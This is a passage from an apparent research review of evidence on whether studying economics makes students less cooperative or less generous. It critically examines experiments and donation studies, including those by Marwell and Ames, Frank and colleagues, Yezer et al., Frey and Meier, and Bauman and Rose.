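| Monday | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left over, so her choice reveals that she prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and again had $2 left over, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. No fixed preferences could produce both choices if she would always like a little more of something.

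Economists measure how bad such a contradiction is by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. With only $8 each day, the shopper would have needed all her money to buy the basket she turned down, and the contradiction would disappear. Her score is therefore 0.8, on a scale where a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

Kim and colleagues found higher scores among the young women they had assigned to the programme. The difference remained after they controlled for changes in cognitive and noncognitive skills, so it did not seem to come only from doing better on tests. Random assignment makes a selection effect unlikely, and the four-year delay is much longer than the few minutes between explanation and choice in most of the axiom experiments.

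However, a high score means only that some set of preferences could account for all of a person's choices, not that she chose well. A miser and a generous person can both score 1, and so can a shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on bread without thinking about it. The programme may have taught the young women to weigh their options more carefully, or it may have made them better at sticking to a simple habit.

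The closest later test, in England, had a different result. In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (2019), James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce used a 1972 reform that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born from September 1957 onwards. People born just before and just after that date should be alike in most ways except for the extra year at school. The researchers had about 2,700 of them make 25 choices involving risk, with real money at stake. The reform had increased people's qualifications and incomes, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of their decisions.

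The English study differed from the Malawi trial in two ways. Its participants were in late middle age, about four decades past their extra year of school, so an effect could have faded or people without the extra year could have caught up through experience. The extra year was also compulsory and in a rich country, whereas the Malawi trial gave a year of support to girls who might otherwise have left school. Still, the English result makes it risky to assume that more schooling generally leads to more consistent choices.

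## The first evidence that economists cooperate less, 1981 to 1993

The best-known claim about teaching economics is that it makes students less willing to cooperate, although neither the independence axiom nor the sunk-cost rule requires anyone to be selfish. The claim goes back to experiments that had little to do with teaching. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) tested whether people free ride as much as economic theory predicts. Economics students took part only in the last of its twelve experiments.

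### Eighty players and 225 tokens

Marwell and Ames ran the experiments by telephone and post. In the basic version, 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each received 225 tokens and learned that they belonged to a group of eighty. A token in the "individual exchange" earned its owner one cent, while a token in the "group exchange" earned the group 2.2 cents on average, which all eighty members shared equally, whether or not they had contributed. An interviewer went through the instructions with each student by phone and called back a day or two later for a decision.

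If everyone put all their tokens into the group exchange, each student would earn $4.95, compared with $2.25 if nobody did. A student who kept all her tokens while the others contributed would earn $6.65. Contributing cost the individual much more than in the five-player game described earlier, because she got back less than 0.03 of each unit she gave, compared with 0.4 in that game.

Even so, the high school students contributed 42 percent of their tokens. Marwell and Ames changed the size of the group, the stakes and what players knew about each other, and people still usually gave between 40 and 60 percent. The average for everyone except the economists was about 49 percent. But 32 first-semester graduate students in economics at the University of Wisconsin contributed only 20 percent in the basic game. Their tokens were worth twice as much, but this probably doesn't explain the difference,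 because high school students who played for the same stakes gave 47 percent.

Before running the experiments, Marwell and Ames asked six prominent economists and a sociologist what would happen. Six of the seven made predictions, and five of those six agreed that according to theory people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. Their own guess was that people would contribute about 20 percent on average, which was far too low for high school students but would have been right for economics graduate students.

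The economics students also had different ideas about fairness. Among the other participants, more than three-quarters thought a fair person would contribute about half her tokens or more, and more than a quarter thought she would contribute all of them. More than a third of the economics students refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify. The rest were much more likely than the other participants to think a fair contribution was little or nothing. The economics students were also about half as likely as the others to say they were concerned about fairness when they decided.

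These answers might help explain the low contributions. Among the other participants, those who gave the most both cared about fairness and thought it required a large contribution. However, participants answered the questions after making their decisions, and someone who had just kept four-fifths of her tokens had a reason to say that fairness was unimportant.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the economists were graduate students and the others were in high school or college. Frank and colleagues doubted that age explained the low contributions, since the older undergraduates in their own experiment cooperated more than the younger ones. If that trend continues after college, the graduate students should have given more than the younger students. But Frank and colleagues admitted that maturity might explain the answers about fairness, because an older student may find "What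 is fair?" a harder question.

They worried more that sex might explain some of the difference between economists and others. Marwell and Ames did not report how many of the economics students were men, but economics graduate programmes were mostly male at the time, while the comparison groups were evenly split between men and women. Men generally cooperate less in these games.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about the effect of training. The economists were graduate students in their first semester, and only two of them could name the theory behind the study. Some had presumably studied economics as undergraduates, but the experiment did not include more advanced economists for comparison. Marwell and Ames suggested that people who like thinking about the rational use of money may choose economics, or that economists may start to behave like the people in their theories. Their data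 could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Dividing ten dollars

A decade later, in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, Carter and Irons (1991) looked for the same difference in the ultimatum game, with $10 to divide. They recruited 43 economics majors and 49 other students. According to Lanteri's *The Moral Trial* (2007), they asked the students how they would divide the money and the smallest amount they would accept.

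| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Would keep as proposer | $6.15 | $5.44 |
| Would offer | $3.85 | $4.56 |
| Smallest amount they would accept | $1.70 | $2.44 |

Both groups were a long way from the textbook prediction, but the economics majors were closer to it in both roles.

An economics student who offers less leaves the other player with less, but one who accepts a low offer that another student would refuse leaves both players with more, because a refusal gives them both nothing. A lower minimum fits the model of the self-interested person, but it would be odd to call it uncooperative.

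Carter and Irons also assigned the roles in a way that makes the offers harder to interpret. Students who did better in a word game became proposers, so a proposer could feel that she had earned a larger share. Frank and colleagues pointed out that economics majors might be especially likely to think this way, because they learn a theory in which workers' wages depend on how much they produce. The same belief could explain why they accepted less, because a student who thinks the winner deserves more has less reason to refuse a small share. On this reading, economics students cared about fairness as much as other students did but had a different idea of what was fair.

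### 267 prisoner's dilemmas

Frank and colleagues, an economist and two psychologists at Cornell University, designed a larger experiment. Students met in groups of three, got to know each other, and then went to separate rooms, where they chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two. They were paid in real dollars, using the payoffs in the table near the start of the report. The experimenters explained the game to everyone and checked afterwards that they had understood it.

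They also took unusual care to keep choices secret. Each student received a single payment that combined her winnings from both games with a random amount, which could be negative, so she and her partners couldn't work out each other's choices. This removed most of the ordinary selfish reasons for cooperating, such as protecting one's reputation or avoiding an awkward conversation later.

Some groups could promise each other not to defect, although the secrecy meant that nobody could enforce a promise. The other groups could talk for up to ten or thirty minutes, depending on the version, but could not make promises about the game. These are the percentages of choices that were defections:

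| | Economics majors | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 games | 60.4 | 38.8 | 21.6 |
| Promises allowed | 28.6 | 25.9 | 2.7 |
| No promises allowed | 71.8 | 47.3 | 24.5 |

The famous overall gap of 21.6 points slightly overstates how much less the economics majors cooperated. Judging from the percentages, about 40 percent of the other students' choices came from the version with promises, compared with only about 26 percent of the economics majors' choices. Both groups cooperated more when they could make promises, so this imbalance by itself widened the overall gap.

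Frank and colleagues dealt with this, and with the greater number of men in economics, by running a regression. They left out the 60 students who had cooperated with one partner and defected against the other, because two choices by the same person are not independent. For the remaining 207, the estimated probability of defecting was

$$0.58 + 0.17\,Econ + 0.24\,Male - 0.07\,Year - 0.09\,Longer - 0.33\,Promises$$

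$Econ$ is 1 for economics majors and $Male$ is 1 for men. $Year$ runs from 1 for first-year students to 4 for final-year students. $Longer$ is 1 if the group had up to thirty minutes to talk but could not make promises, and $Promises$ is 1 if the group could make promises. All variables except $Year$ are otherwise 0.

For first-year students in the version with the shortest conversation, the formula gives women a 51 percent chance of defecting if they aren't economics majors and a 68 percent chance if they are. For men, the figures are 75 and 92 percent. The gap between economics majors and other students is therefore 17 percentage points, smaller than the 24-point gap between men and women.

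The estimate for economics is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true difference of about 2 to 32 points. The estimate averages two very different situations, since economics majors were much more likely than others to defect without promises but hardly more likely with them.

The estimate for men gives a rough idea of how much sex might have mattered in Marwell and Ames's experiment. Suppose all their economists and half their high school students were men, and the 24-point difference between men and women also applied to contributions. The economists would then have given about 12 points less even if economics had no effect, which is more than half of the 22-point gap. The games are too different for this to be more than an illustration, but it shows why Frank and colleagues took the problem seriously.

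### Promises and known cooperators

The results with promises are hard to explain if economics students simply learn to play the dominant strategy. Promises did not change the payoffs, so defecting was still dominant. The researchers recorded some of the conversations, and everyone in the recorded groups promised to cooperate. Most of the economics majors then cooperated. Their defection rate was 43 percentage points lower than in the versions without promises, compared with 21 points lower for other students.

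The economics students may have thought that keeping their word mattered more than a dollar, or they may have felt safer cooperating with someone who had promised to do the same. Either way, they did not treat defection as the right answer in every prisoner's dilemma. Frank and colleagues focused on the versions without promises because they thought these were more like everyday social dilemmas. For example, people seldom get the chance to promise each other in person that they won't litter on a deserted beach.

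In a questionnaire, the researchers asked 31 students in an advanced public finance course and 41 Cornell undergraduates from other subjects the hypothetical question of what they would do if their partner were certain to cooperate. Of the economics students, 58 percent said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of the others. When the partner was certain to defect, 30 of the 31 economics students and 36 of the 41 others said they would defect too.

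These answers suggest that different expectations cannot fully explain the difference. A switch from evidential to causal decision theory cannot explain the answers either, because when a player is certain of her partner's choice, her own choice provides no further evidence about it. Both theories then favour defecting if she cares only about the money. The difference seems to come from what the students valued or thought appropriate.

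Expectations may still partly explain why economics students defected more in the real games. Frank and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that economics students were 42 percent more likely than others to predict that their partners would defect, but they left this figure out of the published paper. The questionnaire also measured only what students said they would do. An economics student who has just learned that defecting is the "correct" answer may be more willing to write it down than to do it to someone she has met.

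The economics students also explained their choices in the paid games differently. Of these students, 31 percent mentioned only features of the game, such as the payoffs, compared with 17 percent of the other students. The others more often mentioned their feelings about their partners or human nature. This fits the idea that a course changes what kind of situation students think they are in, but students who like to think about payoffs may also be more likely to choose economics.

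Economics majors often cooperated, even in these games. Lanteri points out that a defection rate of 60 percent means that 40 percent of their choices were cooperative. A theory that predicts that everyone will defect is therefore rather inaccurate, even for the people who study it.

### Giving to charity

Students in a laboratory may behave differently from professional economists, so Frank and colleagues also sent questionnaires to 1,245 professors in 23 disciplines. They received 576 usable replies, 75 of them from economists. Among economists, 9.3 percent reported giving nothing to charity, compared with 1.1 percent of professors in professional schools such as education and nursing, and between 2.9 and 4.2 percent in the other groups.

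The 9.3 percent of economists who gave nothing were only seven people. At the next highest group's rate of 4.2 percent, about three would have given nothing, so the difference is about four professors.

The rest of the survey reflected less badly on economists. They gave relatively little to large charities such as public television, but their total gifts were slightly above the median for all disciplines. But they also earned more than most other professors. Frank and colleagues estimated everyone's income from years of experience and the salaries at one large private university, and found that economists gave 91 percent of what other professors with the same income would give. Lanteri, citing Frank's later book, reports that on this measure professors of art, architecture and music gave 73 percent, and those in the natural sciences gave 119 percent. Economists also reported slightly more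 volunteering than average and voted almost as often as other professors.

Kirchgaessner (2005), in *(Why) Are Economists Different?*, cautions that surveys like this may not show how people behave. The professors were reporting what they had done, not making a choice in front of a researcher, and people may misremember their gifts or round them up. If economists are just more candid about giving nothing, the survey would exaggerate the difference. The economists had also chosen the field and spent years studying it, so the survey cannot separate selection from training.

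### Younger and older students

Carter and Irons tried to separate the effect of studying economics from the effect of who chooses to study it by comparing first-year students with students in their final year. They concluded that "economists are born, not made", because first-year economics majors already behaved more like the self-interested people in the economic model than other first-years did.

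That is a strong conclusion to draw from 92 students. Split by subject and year, they average 23 per group. A study with groups that small could detect a large training effect but could easily miss a moderate one. Students who left economics before their final year could also have distorted the comparison.

Frank and colleagues made a similar comparison with their prisoner's dilemmas, using only the versions without promises. The table again shows the percentage of choices that were defections.

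| | Economics majors | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years of college | 73.7 | 53.7 | 20.0 |
| Last two years of college | 70.0 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| Difference | −3.7 | −13.5 | 9.8 |

Older students defected much less than younger ones in other subjects, but only slightly less among economics majors. Frank and colleagues took this as some evidence that economics training prevents a drop in defection that would otherwise happen.

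The economics majors did not become less cooperative, though. The case for a training effect depends on assuming that, without economics, they would have become more cooperative at the same rate as other students. Most of the gap was also present in the first two years. Training could account for some of that early gap, since a second-year economics major may already have taken several economics courses, but only about 10 points remain for later training to explain.

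Even those 10 points are uncertain. In their draft, Frank and colleagues estimated that defection was about 3 points lower among older economics majors than younger ones, after controlling for sex and the length of the conversation. The standard error was 16 points, so the true figure could be anything from a fall of about 34 points to a rise of about 29. Among other students, the estimated fall was 16 points, so the data cannot rule out that economics majors were becoming more cooperative just as quickly.

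Carter and Irons's results are compatible with those of Frank and colleagues, though the two papers are often treated as having found opposite things. Both found a difference among students near the beginning of their studies, but neither had a large enough sample to show much about how that difference changed afterwards.

### Two economics classes and an astronomy class

The best evidence about training came from a questionnaire that Frank and colleagues gave to the same students in September and December. They surveyed two introductory microeconomics classes at Cornell and, for comparison, an introductory astronomy class. According to their draft, the classes had 48, 115 and 30 students.

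The first economics lecturer worked on game theory and spent a lot of time on the prisoner's dilemma and on why competition can discourage cooperation. The second specialised in economic development in Maoist China and emphasised these ideas less, although the class used a mainstream textbook. If the self-interest model changes students, it should change those in the first class more.

The questionnaire described two situations. In one, a computer company sends a small business ten computers but bills it for only nine. Students estimated how likely the owner was to report the mistake, and how likely they would be to report it if they were the owner. In the other, someone finds a lost envelope containing $100, with the owner's name and address on it. Students estimated how likely a stranger who found their envelope would be to return the money, and how likely they would be to return it if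 they found a stranger's.

By December, the game theorist's class had the most students whose answers had become less honest, followed by the other economics class and then astronomy. Students had chosen their own lecturers, but the two economics classes had given almost the same average answers in September. Both groups had also chosen to take economics, so selection into the subject cannot easily explain why one class changed more.

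Still, the study had only one lecturer of each kind, and they no doubt differed in more than their interest in game theory. The researchers counted an answer as "less honest" if it fell at all, so a student who went from 90 to 85 percent likely to return the money counted as much as one who went from 90 to 10. They published no test of whether the differences between the classes could be due to chance.

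The draft describes the second economics class differently, reporting no general movement towards more cynical answers. Both accounts could be true, because the published chart shows only the students whose answers became less honest, and just as many students may have become more honest. In that case, though, there is little evidence that an ordinary economics course, without a heavy emphasis on game theory, has an effect.

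Nobody actually had to give back any money. Two of the four questions were about other people's honesty, so they measured what students expected of others. The other two measured what students said they would do themselves, and a student who lowers her estimate of her own honesty may have become less honest or only more realistic about herself.

Frank and colleagues admitted that their evidence for a training effect was "clearly less compelling" than their evidence for a difference between economists and others. But they thought it would be remarkable if years of studying a model that predicts defection had no effect. They urged economists to teach a broader view of human motivation, partly because they doubted that defecting serves a person's own interests. If people can recognise cooperators and choose their partners, cooperators can pair up and earn $2 each, leaving defectors to earn $1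 each from one another. Partners were fixed in their experiment, so defecting always paid more, but people outside a laboratory can often choose whom they deal with.

According to Frey and Meier, the work of Frank and colleagues seems to have convinced most academics that studying economics makes students less cooperative. Yezer et al. (1996) objected in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that economics also teaches students how trade can benefit both sides.

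## The dispute over selection and training, 1993 to 2011

Yezer et al. had noticed in their own classes that most students start economics believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser. A student who believes this is unlikely to be very cooperative, and she may learn more from discovering that both sides can gain from a trade than from hearing again that people are often selfish. An economics course could therefore make students either more or less cooperative.

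Yezer et al. accepted that economics students defect more in games and give less cooperative answers in questionnaires, but doubted that these results showed how the students behave elsewhere.

### What a game measures

A student who has seen the prisoner's dilemma in an exam may treat an experimenter's version as another exam question. If she defects and a student from another department cooperates, they may only have understood the task differently, and might behave the same way as each other towards a stranger in the street.

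Running the same games with more students doesn't answer the objection that economics majors defect only to show what they have learned. But the objection can be overstated. Most of the economics majors at Cornell cooperated once they had promised to. A promise doesn't change the textbook answer, so students who only wanted to show what they had learned should have kept defecting.

Questionnaires also measure candour, so the students who admit that they would keep a stranger's money may simply be the most truthful.

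Yezer et al. also questioned whether more pessimistic answers are a bad result. Suppose students believe before a course that 80 percent of people would return a lost $100, and afterwards that only 30 percent would. Whether the course has misled them depends on how many people really would return it, which the surveys did not measure.

### Repeating the honesty survey

In the autumn of 1993, Yezer et al. asked students at George Washington University the four questions from the Cornell honesty survey at the beginning and end of term. They surveyed introductory classes in biology and psychology, and two in economics. The lecturer of one economics class deliberately emphasised cooperation. The table shows the average likelihoods students gave, in percent.

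| | Economics A | Economics B | Biology | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business owner would report the billing error | 33.4 → 32.1 | 34.4 → 27.3 | 34.0 → 30.9 | 30.8 → 35.4 |
| You would report it | 56.9 → 54.0 | 49.9 → 45.9 | 59.0 → 55.9 | 46.0 → 51.7 |
| A stranger would return your $100 | 24.5 → 28.8 | 23.0 → 24.6 | 25.1 → 25.8 | 28.2 → 26.1 |
| You would return a stranger's $100 | 68.1 → 67.4 | 67.1 → 61.3 | 72.4 → 70.5 | 65.7 → 63.3 |

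Six of the eight economics averages fell, but only two of the sixteen changes in the table were significant even at the 10 percent level, about as many as we would expect by chance. Students in Economics B became less confident that the owner would report the error, while students in Economics A became more confident that a stranger would return their money. Averaged over the four questions, the economics students' answers fell by 2.0 points and the other students' answers by 0.2, so the difference-in-differences estimate is only −1.8 points.

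Yezer et al. concluded that a term of economics had little influence on these attitudes. That is a reasonable reading, but they could easily have missed a modest effect. They kept the questionnaires anonymous to encourage honest answers, so they could compare only class averages and not each student's two sets of answers. They also mistakenly claimed in a footnote that much larger classes would have led to the same conclusions, because the threshold for significance hardly changes above 125 students. The threshold does stay nearly the same, but the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of students. With classes eight times as large, the same changes would have produced t-statistics nearly three times as large.

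Yezer et al.'s criticism of the original survey was more damaging. Frank and colleagues had described the two economics classes at Cornell as giving similar answers at the start of the term. Yezer et al. obtained the unpublished averages and found that the game theorist's class had started considerably more cooperative than the other. A group with unusually high scores tends to score closer to the average when it answers again, so part of that class's decline might have happened with any lecturer.

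Yezer et al. added their own question, which asked students to choose between ten years in which the US economy grew by 7 percent a year and Japan's by 15 percent, and ten years in which the US economy grew by 5 percent a year and Japan's by 4 percent. The first option makes both countries richer. The share of students who preferred the second fell from 61 to 56 percent over the term, with declines in all four classes. Congress was voting on the North American Free Trade Agreement that autumn, and Yezer et al. suspected that the publicity had influenced the students. A researcher who had surveyed only the economics classes might have attributed the change to the teaching.

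### Sixty-four envelopes

Yezer et al. left money in classrooms to find out what students would do when nobody seemed to be testing them. They placed one envelope in each of 64 advanced classes, half of them in economics, shortly before the students arrived. Each envelope was unsealed, stamped and addressed, and contained ten $1 bills and a handwritten note about repaying a loan.

Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes from economics classes (56 percent) and 10 of the 32 from other classes (31 percent). Two economics students said they had tried to find the owner by checking directories and asking the university registrar. Someone who found an envelope in one of the other classes mailed it back empty, with "Mr. IOU" of Bankruptcy City, Mississippi, as the sender.

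Yezer et al. called economics students "substantially more cooperative" in real life than their counterparts, but a difference of eight envelopes, significant only at the 10 percent level, is weak evidence for that claim. Nobody knows who picked up each envelope, so the researchers could not adjust for age or sex, or even check that the finder was majoring in economics. If an economics class overlooked its envelope, students in the next class, usually in another subject, could have found it. Such mix-ups would have made the two return rates more alike, so they can't explain the gap.

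The experiment also cannot separate selection from training, because Yezer et al. did not observe students before they studied economics. One reader suggested to them that advanced economics might be harder than other subjects and so attract more studious, well-behaved students.

The envelopes do show how far what people say they would do can differ from what they do. In the survey, students put the likelihood that they would return $100 at 68 percent on average, and economics students hardly differed from the others. Their fellow students returned 44 percent of the envelopes. The economics students' answers were closer to what economics students did, which fits the idea that they are franker about themselves. But the survey asked about $100 and covered introductory classes, while the envelopes held $10 and went to advanced classes.

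Returning an envelope is also closer to a dictator game than to a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma. It costs the finder $10 and gives the owner $10, so together they are no better off, and the finder doesn't have to predict what a partner will do.

### The reply

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) replied in the same issue with *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* They conceded that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but argued that a training effect followed from three unambiguous points: economics training encourages the view that people act mainly from self-interest, people who take this view expect others to defect in social dilemmas, and people who expect their partners to defect nearly always defect themselves. They thought this placed "a heavy burden of proof" on anyone who denied that economics training inhibits cooperation.

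The last step is the most secure. In the Cornell questionnaire, almost everyone in both groups had said they would defect if they knew their partner would. But the argument doesn't establish how large the effect is. As an invented example, suppose a course gives 10 students in 100 a darker view of human nature, and half of them now expect a partner to defect when they would previously have trusted her. At most five more students in 100 would defect, and none of the experiments up to then could have reliably detected such a small change. Lessons about gains from trade might also make some students more trusting.

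The argument applies only when a person's choice depends on what she expects someone else to do, which is not the case when she finds an envelope. Economics students could therefore return more envelopes than other students and still defect more often in a prisoner's dilemma. Gerlach later found some support for an explanation based on expectations. In his experiment, economics students mentioned fairness about as often as other students and had a similar idea of what was fair, so scepticism about other people was the most likely of the three explanations he tested.

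### Paying dues

Laband and Beil (1999) studied working academics instead of students in *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?* The American professional associations for economists, political scientists and sociologists charged higher dues to members with higher incomes, but relied on members to report their incomes honestly. Laband and Beil surveyed members about their incomes and compared the results with what members had reported when paying dues (Rasmusen 2004, *Are Economists Selfish?*). If many more members claim a low income on the dues form than in the survey, some of them are probably cheating.

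Sociologists cheated more than economists, but their associations charged different amounts, so members had different amounts to gain by lying. Frey and Meier write in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* that Laband and Beil believed the professions did not differ significantly once this was accounted for.

Members filling in a dues form had no reason to think they were in an experiment, so this is good evidence about everyday honesty. But someone who lies on the form may also lie in the survey or throw it away. The members had also all finished their training long before, so equal honesty could result from two opposite effects, if honest people are drawn to economics and then become less honest by studying it.

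### Two funds in Zurich

Frey and Meier were able to follow the same people over several years. All students at the University of Zurich had to renew their registration each semester, and could choose on the form to give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund for cheap loans to needy students, and 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. They gave nothing unless they ticked a box. Students renewing their registration were also much less likely than participants in an experiment to think that somebody was testing their grasp of game theory. Frey and Meier obtained 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students over five semesters from the winter of 1998/99.

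Economics students at Zurich spent about two years on a basic stage, which ended with an exam in microeconomics and macroeconomics. Those who passed moved to the main stage and chose between political economics, which American universities call economics, and business economics, which is closer to business administration. Students of political economics learned the most theory, so if the theory makes people selfish, it should have changed them most.

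These are the percentages of decisions in which students gave to at least one fund:

| | Economics students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lectures | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| Basic stage, including first decision | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| Main stage | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| Doctoral students | 61.3 | 60.6 |

The economics students gave less often than the others even before their first lecture, which is evidence of selection. After controlling for age, sex and other characteristics, Frey and Meier estimated that economics students were still about 3 percentage points less likely to give.

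The gap then grows to about 14 points in the main stage, but training may not explain the increase, because many students fail the exam and those who remain are not a fair sample of those who began. Nearly all of the wider gap also comes from business economists, who gave in 54 percent of their main-stage decisions, compared with 66 percent for political economists. Frey and Meier observed some of these students earlier, when they were all taking the same basic course. Future business economists gave 61 percent of the time and future political economists 73 percent, so most of the difference between the two groups existed before they chose their specialism.

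Both groups gave about 7 points less in the main stage than these earlier figures. This does not necessarily show a decline, because the earlier figures cover only the students who happened to specialise during the five semesters. To avoid comparing different people, Frey and Meier also used a model with a constant for each student, like the regression described near the start of the report. Students who always gave or never gave add no information to such a model, so it covers only the 7,129 who changed their decision at least once.

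Among these students, each extra semester of economics slightly lowered the estimated chance of giving. Entering the main stage raised that chance slightly for business economists and by much more for political economists. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Frey and Meier concluded that studying economics does not make students less generous.

The estimates are less precise than the size of the data set suggests. For a student who would otherwise have a 50% chance of giving, the estimated effect of eight semesters of economics is to lower that chance by about 5 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 7. Frey and Meier found no good evidence of a training effect, but a moderate one could still exist.

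One of Frey and Meier's results counts against their conclusion. In the same model, students in other subjects became more willing to give after their first decision, while economics students did not, and this difference was statistically significant. Frey and Meier took it to mean that economics students did not change. Under the difference-in-differences method, however, it counts as a training effect, because that method measures the economics students' change against the change in other students. Frank and colleagues had seen a similar pattern at Cornell. The result is still weak evidence, because the simple averages show the gap narrowing slightly over the same period, and because new students' classmates, as well as their lecturers, may have influenced them.

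Frey and Meier also compared economics with other subjects, which few earlier researchers could do on this scale. The table shows differences from arts students in percentage points, after controls. The right-hand column shows the additional difference in the main stage.

| | At the basic stage | Added in the main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Theology | +7.6 | −0.3 |
| Medicine | +1.0 | −4.2 |
| Natural science | −2.1 | −4.1 |
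| Law | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Veterinary medicine | −5.5 | −8.0 |
| Political economics | −6.6 | +3.3 |
| Business economics | −6.6 | −7.5 |

Political economists and business economists have the same figure at the basic stage because they had not yet split into separate groups. The rise for political economists could easily be due to chance.

Compared with arts students, veterinary students became less generous by about as much as business economics students did, though they had presumably not been taught about *homo economicus*. Frey and Meier would have seen what looked like a substantial training effect if they had compared the business economics students only with theology students, and no effect if they had compared them only with veterinary students. The earlier studies had mostly used one or two comparison groups, such as the astronomy class at Cornell.

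### Two campaign groups in Washington

In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) ran a similar study at the University of Washington but also looked at students who took economics courses without majoring in the subject. These students matter because most people who take an economics course do not become economists.

Bauman (2011) described the study for newspaper readers in *The Dismal Education*. Between 1999 and 2002, students registering online each quarter could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied for reasonable tuition fees and better financial aid. Bauman and Rose had records of 8,743 students' majors, when they took economics and whether they gave. In a given quarter, about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For ATN the figures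 were 10 percent and almost 15 percent.

Future economics majors gave less even before their first economics course, and taking more courses had no significant negative effect on their later giving. But among students who did not major in economics, giving fell after an economics class. In a blog post about the paper, Guptara (2011) reports a reduction of 2 percent for an introductory microeconomics course and between 3.7 and 7.9 percent for an intermediate one, but does not make clear whether these are percentage points. When only about one student in ten gives, a fall of 5 percentage points would halve the rate, while a fall of 5 percent would lower it only to about 9.5 percent.

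Because Bauman and Rose compared students before and after they took economics, fixed differences between students, such as sex or family background, cannot explain the fall, but changes over time could. In *The evolution of preferences and charitable giving*, Eckel, Sinha and Wilson (2023) followed one cohort of students for five years and found that altruism and giving declined over the university years. A comparison with students who took no economics helps account for a general decline like this. But it doesn't rule out that a student signed up for economics because her plans had already changed, perhaps towards a career in business, and would have stopped giving anyway.

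Bauman suggested that the non-majors had suffered a "loss of innocence" in the economics class, while majors had less room to change because they had either lost their innocence in high school or were "born guilty".

The arithmetic gives this argument some support. If a course made one donor in five stop giving, the share of non-majors who give to ATN would fall from 15 to 12 percent, and the share of majors from 10 to 8 percent. The fall among majors is smaller and there are fewer majors, so researchers could miss it even though the proportional effect was the same in both groups. Failing to find an effect among majors is therefore not good evidence that the course didn't affect them.

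The explanation fits economics students in general less well. More than two-thirds of new economics students at Zurich gave to at least one fund, so they had room to become less generous, yet Frey and Meier did not find a clear fall among them either. The high school version also has little support. Bauman mentions research suggesting that studying economics before university reduces giving. Students at Zurich who had specialised in economics at school were 3.9 points less likely to give, but Frey and Meier warned that this could reflect either selection or training at school.

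### Does refusing show selfishness?

An early draft by Bauman and Rose was titled *Why Are Economics Students More Selfish than the Rest?* The published version uses "donate less" instead of "more selfish". Donating less isn't necessarily selfish, because a student may refuse to support a campaign that she thinks is useless or harmful.

The economist Steven Landsburg made this objection in *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, and another economics blog, Offsetting Behaviour, developed it. An economics student might oppose WashPIRG's politics, or see ATN as harmful because she thinks university subsidies mostly benefit the middle class. Offsetting Behaviour also mentions research by David Fielding and others in which economics students gave more generously than other students to World Vision, a charity that helps poor people.

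Bauman replied that the merits of the groups were mostly irrelevant, since a purely self-interested student would give nothing to either. That is true, but a student who gives nothing isn't necessarily self-interested. On his website, Stand-Up Economist, Bauman quotes the more careful ending of the journal article, where he and Rose accept that training might reduce giving to some causes by making students "more educated" rather than more selfish. They thought this less likely for ATN, which aimed to bring students money from outside.

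The Zurich funds were less political, but the same problem arises there. In an online survey of 2,321 students, Frey and Meier found that economics students were more critical of the funds and further to the right politically, and that both attitudes were associated with giving less. Donation records are better evidence of what people actually choose than of why they choose it. A course that changed only a student's opinion of lobbying would look the same in the data as one that made her greedy.

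### The balance by 2011

The two donation studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found a clear decline among economics majors, and the Washington decline was among students whom Frey and Meier had not examined separately. The results also don't support the worry that people who choose economics are unusually susceptible to its message, since the students who had not chosen it changed more, if anything.

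Smaller studies, which Etzioni reviewed in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (2015), mostly favoured selection. Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi (1993) found that beginners and advanced economics students gave similar answers when asked whether it was fair for a seller to charge more for water on a hot day. Frank and Schulze (2000) found that older economics students were no more willing to take a bribe than younger ones, and Gandal and colleagues (2005) found that economics students' values had not become more self-interested after a year. By contrast, Faravelli (2007) found that advanced economics students were less likely than beginners to favour equal divisions. Students dropping out may skew comparisons between beginners and advanced students.

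Etzioni concluded that selection and training both play a part. The case for selection was strong by then, at least for giving, because researchers in Zurich and Washington had seen the difference before students took any economics at university. His case for training relied heavily on the honesty survey at Cornell. He wrote that the two economics classes started the term at the same level, and did not mention the averages that Yezer et al. used to dispute this.

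Better evidence that teaching can change behaviour came from a voting experiment that Frey and Meier mention in a footnote. During a national election campaign in Canada, Blais and Young (1999) gave students a talk of 10 to 12 minutes on the economist Anthony Downs's model of voting. In this model, a citizen weighs the time and effort of voting against the benefit of her side winning multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result. That chance is tiny, so staying at home usually looks better. The talk reduced turnout among the students by 7 percentage points. It may have led them to apply this calculation without making them more selfish or less concerned about who won.

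## Assigned lessons and before-and-after studies since 2016

Short lessons such as the Canadian voting talk are easy to assign at random, and Ifcher and Zarghamee assigned their three short texts on game theory this way in 2016. They invited every first- and second-year student at Santa Clara University in California, and 276 came to sessions of about an hour. Each student played the same four games before and after reading one of the texts.

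### How to play games, and how to design them

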